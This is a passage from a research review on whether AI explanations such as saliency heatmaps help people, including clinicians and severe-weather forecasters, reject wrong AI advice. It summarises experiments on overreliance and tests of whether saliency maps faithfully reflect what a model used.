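In the third experiment, however, about 1,000 participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for the difference. Participants in the earlier experiments had first guessed what the model would predict, and those who knew the formula may have become anchored on a high number. Or the formula may have given them so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination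 of rooms.

The researchers dropped the guessing step from the fourth experiment, which removed that source of anchoring. The formula still made people worse at correcting the price. But half of the 800 participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the formula had no significant effect. This supports the idea that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Similarly, reading a list of predictors leaves a forecaster less time for the radar image, which may contain the sign that something is wrong.

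### Real, misleading and random saliency maps

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) found no effect from explanations. In the study, 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. The design resembles the four-group experiment described earlier for forecasters. One group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction, one also saw a real attribution heatmap, and others saw faulty heatmaps instead.

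The real heatmaps came from integrated gradients and mostly highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. One kind of faulty heatmap came from a different model, which the researchers trained on altered photographs so that it learned to use the background. Another highlighted random areas near the edge of the picture. All these groups saw predictions from the same good model, so only the explanations differed.

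| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions helped people, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant difference to their errors or to how closely they followed the model. This was true even when the model's prediction was poor. When a person would have guessed well and the model was far off, seeing the prediction tended to make the guess worse, and a real heatmap did not prevent this.

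The experiment does not rule out a modest persuasive effect. Its results are compatible with the real heatmap moving guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the model's predictions, or with the random heatmap moving them up to 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues note that shifts of this size would be 30–40% of the usual gap between the guesses and the predictions.

Participants' comments suggest that the heatmaps mattered so little because many people went by whether the predicted age sounded right, though some noticed that the faulty heatmaps were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Most people have some idea of how old someone looks, and these participants took only about six seconds over each face. People reading hotel reviews had no similar sense of the right answer, which may be why even a random heatmap influenced them. Asking people how understandable and reasonable an explanation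 is would be a poor way to find out whether it is faulty, since participants on average gave the random face heatmaps 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for the real ones.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for yes-or-no predictions from real-world data. People tended to do better with the AI's predictions than without them, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

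More recently, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency methods in an experiment and analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw heatmaps from only one method. Grad-CAM colours the broad regions that contributed most to the classification, guided backpropagation tends to trace the edges of objects, and LIME marks off separate sections of the image.

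Participants saw three photographs of one kind of object, such as ostriches, with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the model classified that kind of object correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, about two points less than with guided backpropagation and three points less than with LIME. Participants' predictions for individual photographs were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 40% of the time with LIME. Participants' trust in the model did not differ between the methods.

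The choice of method can thus affect how well people understand a model without affecting how much they trust it. But every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no heatmap. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject advice, so the experiment gives no values for *a* or *b*.

Kares and colleagues also scored the heatmaps on seven mathematical measures. Guided backpropagation did best on four, including a deletion test much like the one the Korean developers used to choose integrated gradients for their rainfall display, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Within two of the three groups, people made better estimates from heatmaps with better deletion scores, so the test has some value, but a developer could not rely on it to choose between methods.

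### How an explanation persuades

These experiments point to several ways in which an explanation can raise acceptance without helping people judge the answer.

One possible reason is that an explanation makes an AI seem competent. The random hotel-review heatmaps are the best evidence for this, because they contained no information about why the model had given its answer. Bansal and colleagues cite a similar finding from psychology, that people tend to agree with a claim when someone explains it to them, even if the explanation is wrong.

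Highlighting also draws attention to one side of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens with praise and ends in disappointment. If the AI wrongly calls it positive and highlights only the first sentence, a reader may stop there. Some participants used the highlights to skim. In the pilot study on beer reviews, acceptance of wrong answers rose less when the display also marked words that counted against the AI's answer.

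A list of predictors shown beside a low tornado probability could be one-sided in the same way if it ranks the rotation that worried the forecaster near the bottom or omits it.

People can also interpret an explanation to fit what they already think. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people feel reassured when the listed features match their intuition, and that when the features don't match, people often find it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the advice. This could be a particular problem for forecasters who compare guidance with their conceptual models.

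Timing may matter too. Most of these displays showed the AI's answer and its justification before people had formed their own view, and that answer can anchor their judgment. The apartment experiments are consistent with this, since the formula did no measurable harm when people made their own estimates first.

All of these accounts suggest that people read explanations carelessly. But that may be sensible when working through an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone.

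### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the risk of following it blindly. They suggest that the explanations in earlier experiments saved people almost no effort. For example, people had to read a passage to check the AI's argument about it. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the AI much easier than solving the problem alone.

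Five studies with 731 online participants tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it with their eyes could find the mistake.

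In the first study, showing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), which are laborious to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit, and they were more accurate overall. This is the opposite of the beer-review result.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then changed how much effort checking took. When the explanation gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from overreliance with no explanation. When the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

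In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the fifth, participants could give up part of their payment for an explanation, and they gave up more when the explanation saved them more work. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

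This is strong evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, since the researchers changed one cost or benefit at a time and the results mostly matched their predictions. But the explanations were unusually good. The researchers wrote them so that the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error, and participants practised with feedback before the test.

An attribution heatmap does not expose an error as plainly as a maze path that runs through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on images give incomplete information about how a model works, and that SHAP values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. A forecaster given either one still has to interpret the storm to judge the model's probability.

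Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps people make a particular decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. They call this verification, a word that means something else in meteorology. They think an explanation's fidelity to the model's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision, because a faithful explanation may be impossible to check, while one that the AI made up afterwards may still let someone confirm the answer.

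They illustrate this with highlighted text. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some enthusiastic phrases, the explanation looks similar, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the label.

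To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They count an explanation as successful only if it helped people and the AI together do better than either did alone. Explanations succeeded in five tasks, including the mazes, and Fok and Weld judged that people could check the answer only in those five. In 21 tasks, people and the AI together did not beat the better of the two. In the other three they did, but people did just as well without the explanation.

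The match is striking but weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified published experiments whose results were already available, and how checkable an explanation is is harder to measure than the number of right answers. Their standard is also demanding, because an explanation could help people catch some errors without making them better than the AI. The maze studies are more convincing on this point, because the researchers deliberately varied how easy checking was.

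Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can help by exposing a serious flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and its heatmap highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. It can also be right for bad reasons, so someone who rejects every answer with a strange explanation will reject some correct ones.

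Weather is uncertain in a way that mazes are not. A path either crosses a wall or does not, but two storms that look identical on every available display may develop differently, and no explanation of the model can show a forecaster in advance which one will produce a tornado. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes, which is how the rates *a* and *b* measure it. They would call it appropriate to follow an AI whenever it should be expected to do better than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. This is a fair objection to blaming a forecaster for one missed tornado, but it has less force when researchers compare randomly assigned groups over many storms, because both groups face the same bad luck.

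An explanation could still make part of a forecast easier to check by showing which input to compare with observations. This could reveal bad data, though it would not prove the forecast right.

Consistent with this account, DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in its explainable-AI programme that explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the situation was unusual. But with the beer reviews and the three-bathroom apartment, the harm from explanations came when the AI was wrong. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on whether people can recognise the error in what they see. People can easily tell that a path through a wall is wrong, but highlighting a compliment in a negative review makes the AI's error harder to notice.

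### What the meta-analyses can and cannot settle

Several researchers have pooled experiments like these, and their findings on average accuracy mostly agree. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with explained AI advice than on their own, but no better than when they saw the AI's predictions without explanations. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) also found that explained advice improved performance in classification tasks, but concluded that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

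In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled data from 4,589 participants to compare decisions made with explained AI support to unaided decisions. That comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice, and neither can the 2022 testbed experiment with severe-storm guidance.

The largest of these analyses, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggest that the field give this question less attention.

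That advice may go too far, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that differed in many ways besides the explanation. They also acknowledge having too few experiments to detect whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. Highlighted paths in large mazes and highlighted words in beer reviews had opposite effects on overreliance, but a single average would combine them.

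Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people accepted more advice. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the beer-review experiment looks the same as one in which participants ignored the explanations. The pooled results are good evidence that explanations rarely improve average accuracy much, but they neither confirm nor refute that explanations make people accept more wrong advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination usually beat both, and when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment they cite, which used the same kind of display for different tasks, people scored 55% on fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues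 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which would make their own skill more important than anything on the display.

### How general is the effect?

Explanations have increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice often enough that developers should expect this effect and test for it. However, it doesn't always occur, and the evidence is more limited than its reputation suggests. The clearest results for wrong advice come from 8 beer reviews, 7 law-school questions and a couple of invented apartments, and different mistakes in the advice might have produced different results.

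Explanations seem most likely to increase acceptance of AI advice, including wrong advice, when they point to influential inputs that are not enough to determine the answer, and when people have little other information. The effect is weaker or absent when people can judge the answer themselves, as with faces, or have seen the AI make obvious mistakes, as with book reviews. Explanations can reduce acceptance of wrong advice when they make the error easy to see.

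Saliency explanations mostly cannot settle the question. Among the experiments described here that used them and recorded people's decisions, only the one with book reviews gave any sign that they helped people reject wrong advice. That result may be due more to the feedback after each review than to the highlighted words.

Nearly all the participants were online workers with a few minutes of practice, which limits how far the results apply to forecasters. These workers could not use a highlighted word in a hotel review to check the AI's advice, because they did not know what distinguishes a fake review. A forecaster who knows a model's failure modes could see a familiar warning sign at the top of a list and recognize that the model might be wrong, much as the maze solvers did when they saw a path through a wall.

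## Do experts respond to explanations differently?

Experts sometimes use an explanation to catch an AI's mistake, but trials in medicine suggest that expertise alone doesn't make this likely. Medicine is the closest tested comparison with forecasting because clinicians also interpret images, understand much of what causes the patterns they see, and make decisions in which an error can cost a life. In a trial with 457 hospital clinicians, heatmaps did little or nothing to protect them from a biased model.

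### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

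Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed the first two patients without AI. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, six more came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The explanations were heatmaps, which Michigan Engineering describes as highlighting the areas of the X-ray that the model used most.

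Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. McKnight's Senior Living reports how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, the heatmaps restored about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians lost because of the biased predictions. With the standard model, the difference was smaller, at 1.5 points.

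This result differs from the beer-review experiment, in which explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Here the bad advice itself lowered clinicians' accuracy, and most of the drop remained when they also saw heatmaps. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency but omits the larger drop among clinicians who saw no explanation.

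In e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour explains the failure by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap over the wrong part of an X-ray is a warning only to someone who knows that this part should not matter. The participants routinely treat respiratory failure, but most hospital clinicians don't specialize in reading X-rays, so it is unclear whether radiologists would have done better.

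### Arrows for radiologists and for other doctors

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis as advice. On four of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. A radiologist on the research team prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

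Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 points, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and the radiologists' accuracy by 3.41 points, which was not (*p* = 0.120). The published analysis did not test the difference between these effects, and they may not reliably differ even though only one was significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations help novices but not experts. The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them considerably more.

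A more serious limitation for this question is that the advice was always right. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the participant agreed with the advice, so "accuracy" in this experiment is the acceptance rate for right advice, *a*. The arrows reduced underreliance among non-radiologists, but it is unknown whether they would also have increased overreliance, *b*. Gaube and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because participants in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject inaccurate advice.

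The arrows had little effect on how confident participants felt in their diagnoses. Radiologists reported more confidence when they thought the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate.

### Boxes, prototypes and wrong advice

In an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which some of the AI's advice was wrong, local explanations made radiologists more accurate than global ones did, but only when the AI was right. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a paper on AI for scoring sleep recordings, reports the finding without that condition.

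Prinster and colleagues recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. Half of the design concerned the type of explanation, which stayed the same for each participant. Local explanations were boxes drawn around the important regions of the X-ray. "Global" ones placed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. (Unlike permutation importance, this is still shown for one case at a time. It is global in the sense that it illustrates the model's general way of deciding, by comparison with typical images.)

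| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice. Participants judged only 429 wrong suggestions, which the researchers think may have been too few to detect an effect. When the AI was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses in each group were also wrong.

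The researchers also measured how quickly participants moved towards the AI's answer, which they call "reliance without verification". Participants moved faster with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. So the boxes may have improved accuracy partly by getting doctors to agree sooner with an AI that was usually right, which is the persuasive effect that worries critics of explanations. At face value, the accuracy figures would still favour boxes whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But that calculation treats every error as equally serious, and a missed tornado is more serious than most forecasting errors.

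Two cases suggest when a box is useful. In one, the patient had a broken rib, which is easy to miss. When the AI correctly reported a fracture, 64% of participants with boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. A box around a rib shows the doctor where to look, and the doctor can then see the break. In the other case, the X-ray was normal, but the AI sometimes wrongly reported pneumonia in part of the left lung. Only 6 of 28 participants with boxes overruled it and gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with the typical example. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the pattern is plausible, because a box could lead a doctor to see a problem in a normal X-ray.

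When the AI was right, whether boxes helped depended on the doctor's expertise and the AI's reported confidence. Radiologists did better with boxes only when that confidence was low, and other doctors only when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of typical examples shown with low confidence.

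The type of explanation didn't change how useful participants found the advice or how confident they were, so the doctors seem to have been unaware of the effect. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that boxes are better than no explanation. "Expert" is also a loose description of the participants, since 166 of the 220 were residents, still in specialist training, and the median time in practice was three years.

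### Specialists who saw heatmaps

Heatmaps did help radiologists in one experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a heatmap. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased lungs and their accuracy on healthy lungs. The heatmap group averaged 83.8% and the other group 79.1%.

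Both groups detected disease in 90.4% of the cases where it was present. Balanced accuracy averages the rates for diseased and healthy lungs, so the whole gain came from the healthy ones. The radiologists with heatmaps correctly identified about 77% of healthy lungs, and the others about 68%. In forecasting terms, the heatmaps reduced false alarms without changing the number of missed events. This is the best evidence that experts can benefit from a saliency explanation beyond the benefit of the prediction itself, although the 95% confidence interval for the gain in balanced accuracy runs from about 1 to 8 points.

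In a study of neurosurgeons, heatmaps produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy beyond that from AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an image. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with heatmaps. Because heatmaps always came last, even that last small rise could reflect practice. The reviewers rated this study as one of only eight, 15.7% of those they examined, with a low risk of bias.

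Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A suspected lung lesion is a visible spot, so a radiologist can check whether the highlighted area is actually a blood vessel or a rib. Highlighting adds less when a surgeon already knows from the prediction what to look for, or when the answer depends on the whole image.

More recent evidence on how experts handle wrong advice is discouraging. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each of several kinds of explanation. They trusted half of the incorrect ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the most successful display, which put a box around the finding and added a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one wrong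 diagnosis per method, so the ranking of the methods could depend on which cases the researchers chose.

Specialists can also reject a heatmap. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists evaluated a model for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlighting and of colour in irrelevant places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Laypeople, by contrast, gave fairly good ratings to random heatmaps on photographs of faces, which suggests that experts are harder to impress. But distrust helps only if the model is inaccurate, and a crude heatmap could lead forecasters to ignore an accurate one.

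Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that they check new guidance against their conceptual models. A melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured something similar by comparing the lesion features clinicians chose as reasons for their diagnosis with those the AI gave. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, greater overlap in their reasons was associated with only slightly higher trust (correlation 0.087). The analysis left out cases in which they disagreed on the diagnosis, where the reasons would matter most.

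### Experience protects people only partly

If knowledge of the task is what lets people resist bad advice, the most experienced should resist it best, and to some extent they do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI's suggested rating for each. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

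The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave a correct rating about 26 percentage points more often than the other group, but they were still incorrect more than half the time. The experiment varied the advice, not an explanation, so it can't show whether a heatmap would have helped either group. But it is a reason not to assume that a veteran forecaster will recognize bad guidance.

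### Reasons to expect less overreliance from forecasters

Forecasters usually find out soon whether they were right. They can check a hail forecast for the next hour against reports the same evening, while a hospital doctor may never learn that a discharged patient had a different disease. Forecasters ought to learn from regular verification when guidance fails. Feedback may have helped participants in the book-review experiment discount the AI, but Bansal and colleagues did not vary the feedback. No trial appears to have tested whether verification makes forecasters more selective about following explained guidance.

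Verification also scores the forecast, not the explanation. Suppose a display gives a low flash rate as the main reason for a 2% tornado probability, and no tornado forms. The forecaster may come to trust that reason, even though nearly all such storms produce no tornado, whatever reason the display gives.

A second protection could be the number of other sources forecasters have. Radar, satellite images, physics-based models and spotters can all contradict a machine-learning probability. But the clinicians in the Jabbour trial also had several sources, including the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and the X-ray itself, and the biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Other evidence evidently protects people only if they consult it and give it enough weight. Some of a forecaster's sources are also less independent than they look, since ProbSevere draws on the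 same radar and lightning data that the forecaster would use to check it. Nobody has tested how far independent evidence protects forecasters from a misleading explanation.

Forecasters' long practice in correcting models is perhaps the best argument in their favour. They also have a record of good judgement. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, reports that temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with one another, whereas many studies of experts in other fields found otherwise. The forecasters also beat an operational forecasting model.

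So results from doctors may underestimate forecasters. But beating a familiar model at predicting temperature is a different skill from noticing that a new tornado model is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, experience with the task partly protected readers against wrong AI advice. The combination of an explanation and experience in correcting a particular model's bias remains untested.

### More information can leave forecasts no better

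An explanation gives forecasters more information to read, and the question of whether extra information helps them predates machine-learning guidance. Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992) approached it in *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting* by dividing skill into components. A research proposal from that period, listed by Grantome, separates acquiring information from processing it into a judgement. It starts from the premise that forecasters use new information less well than people expect, and proposes to examine how this gap widens as information increases in quantity and complexity.

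An explanation can contain useful information and still make a forecaster slightly less accurate, if the forecaster uses it inconsistently. In a common model of judgement, a person's accuracy is roughly how well the available information predicts the event multiplied by how consistently the person uses it, with both measured from 0 to 1. Suppose the standard displays allow a correlation with hail size of at most 0.70, and a forecaster uses them with a consistency of 0.95. The forecaster's accuracy is then 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Adding an explanation raises the highest possible correlation to 0.72, but the forecaster reads it closely on some days and skips it on others, so consistency drops to 0.90. Accuracy then falls to 0.72 × 0.90 = 0.648.

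Those numbers are invented, and the evidence from real forecasters is weaker than the argument. Stewart's 1997 analysis found that the forecasters did about as well as a linear regression, which gives each predictor a fixed weight. That is impressive for a person, but it is no evidence that the forecasters extracted much information that a fixed formula could not.

By contrast, Haugen, Birkenheuer and colleagues (1984) reported results suggesting that better technology and training could improve short-term forecasts. They compared forecasts made on the standard workstation of the time with forecasts made on a more advanced one called PROFS, but the samples were too small for a definite answer. In the 2022 testbed experiment, the group that viewed more products also issued better outlooks, but it had the machine-learning guidance too.

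This means developers can't assume an explanation helps just because it is accurate and forecasters have it on the screen, but it doesn't prove that an explanation would make forecasts worse.

### Reasons to expect as much overreliance, or more

The most obvious difference between the doctors in the chest X-ray experiments and working forecasters is time pressure. The doctors could take as long as they liked, and Prinster and colleagues list the lack of real time pressure among their study's limitations. If checking an explanation takes longer than accepting the probability, a busy forecaster will often accept the probability without checking, as we would expect from the maze experiments.

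Harvey and colleagues use signal detection theory to study how time pressure from frequent weather activity affects forecasters' judgements. The theory distinguishes between how well forecasters can tell dangerous storms from harmless ones and how readily they call a storm dangerous. This distinction would help in a trial of explanations, because a hurried forecaster might issue more warnings without being any better at choosing which storms need them. No one has studied how time pressure affects forecasters' use of explanations.

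The argument from feedback is also weaker for severe weather, because severe events are rare. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's maximum temperature gets 50 informative scores in 50 days. But suppose the same forecaster sees 50 storms to which the guidance gives a 2% tornado probability, when the true rate for such storms is 6%. On average, three of them will produce tornadoes, but there is nearly a one in five chance that no more than one will, which is about what the forecaster would expect if 2% were correct. The forecaster could therefore see a whole season of these storms and conclude that the guidance was fine. Pooled verification from many offices could reveal the error to forecasters much sooner if the results reached them in a form they could remember. This calculation illustrates how little one person can learn from rare events, but it doesn't estimate how much forecasters would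 over-rely on the guidance as a result.

Forecasters build their knowledge of familiar guidance over years, and some of it no longer applies when developers replace a model, as they did with ProbSevere in 2025. A forecaster using a new version is in much the same position as the doctors in these trials, who met an unfamiliar AI and saw it handle only a few cases. Gaube and colleagues and Prinster and colleagues also told participants that the AI performed as well as experts, much as a developer might present good verification scores when introducing a model. The medical results should therefore transfer best to the first weeks with a new tool. A trial could follow forecasters through a season to measure how quickly their reliance becomes more selective after that.

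The task itself also puts forecasters at a disadvantage. A doctor who looks where the box points on an X-ray can see the broken rib, but a forecaster looking at a radar image cannot yet see a tornado that will form in 40 minutes. The forecaster can confirm that the highlighted rotation exists, but still has to judge what it will become. If explanations helped the radiologists because they could check the highlighted place, heatmaps should help less with forecasts than with X-rays. No experiment has compared the two directly, but researchers could test the idea within meteorology by giving forecasters the same kind of heatmap for a task whose answer is already on the screen, such as spotting false radar echoes, and for predicting the next hour's tornadoes.

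## Can a saliency map show that a weather model is physically sound or about to fail?

Forecasters mainly want to know whether a model works in a way that makes physical sense and when it tends to go wrong. A saliency map can help them judge whether the model makes physical sense if someone knows independently what a sound model should use. It is much less useful for detecting that a particular day's forecast is wrong.

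### Fidelity and physical plausibility

A map may look sensible without reflecting what the model computed, and it may reflect the model exactly while looking strange.

| | Map looks physically plausible | Map looks physically implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **High fidelity** | The model uses what a meteorologist would expect, though its forecast may still be wrong | The model has a fault, or has found a real pattern that meteorologists don't know |
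| **Low fidelity** | False reassurance: the model may be using something else | False alarm: the model may be sound |

Forecasters can judge whether a saliency map looks plausible, but not its fidelity, meaning how accurately it shows what the model used. A plausible map with low fidelity is therefore dangerous. Suppose a tornado model has learned to respond to false echoes near one radar site, but the map highlights the rotating storm. The forecaster expects to see the storm highlighted, and so trusts a probability that was based on the false echoes.

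A forecast can be wrong even when its saliency map is faithful and plausible, as with the earlier storm that had little lightning and a 2% tornado probability.

Scientists often judge explanations by whether they look physically reasonable. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, warn that a model may not use the strategy that makes sense to a human, and that scientists can disagree about what makes sense, especially in complex problems.

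The more often unsound models produce plausible saliency maps, the less a plausible map should reassure anyone. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is sound, and that sound models produce plausible maps 90% of the time. If unsound models produce them 30% of the time, seeing a plausible map raises the chance that the model is sound from 80% to 92%. If unsound models produce them 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 82%. Researchers can roughly estimate how often unsound models produce plausible maps by breaking models on purpose and checking their maps.

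### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a faithful heatmap for a photograph of a bird should change drastically.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers scrambled. The heatmaps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. Only the signs changed quickly, so areas that had counted for an answer might now count against it. Someone looking only at which areas were brightest could easily have missed the change.

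In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet integrated gradients still highlighted the shape of a handwritten digit. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

The formula for integrated gradients helps explain this. It multiplies an average gradient by each input's difference from the baseline, so large inputs tend to get large attributions. For example, suppose a linear model has two radar pixels as inputs, a strong echo of 50 and a weak one of 2, and the baseline is an empty screen. With trained weights of 0.01 and 0.03, the attributions are 0.50 and 0.06. With random weights of −0.02 and 0.01, they are −1.00 and 0.02. The strong echo dominates both maps, even though the second model is untrained.

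With this baseline, a pixel with no echo always gets a saliency score of zero, even if the absence of rain there affected the forecast. Mamalakis and colleagues list this failure on zero inputs among the problems that geoscientists have overlooked. Adebayo and colleagues found that the shape of the input dominated the saliency map most when much of the image was empty. They didn't test weather models, but many radar images are mostly empty too.

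These tests rule out methods whose heatmaps would look much the same for a model that had learned nothing useful, but a method that passes may still produce inaccurate heatmaps.

### A climate problem with a known answer

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the map should look like. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, invented a climate problem for this purpose. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, or departures from the seasonal average, with spatial correlations taken from real observations. Each map had 458 grid points. A formula turned it into one number, representing something like the climate of a region:

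$$F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + \dots + C_{458}(X_{458})$$

Each function *C* depends on the temperature at one point and is zero when that temperature is average. Its graph is a line with several bends. Because the formula only adds these terms, each point's true contribution is the value of its own term.

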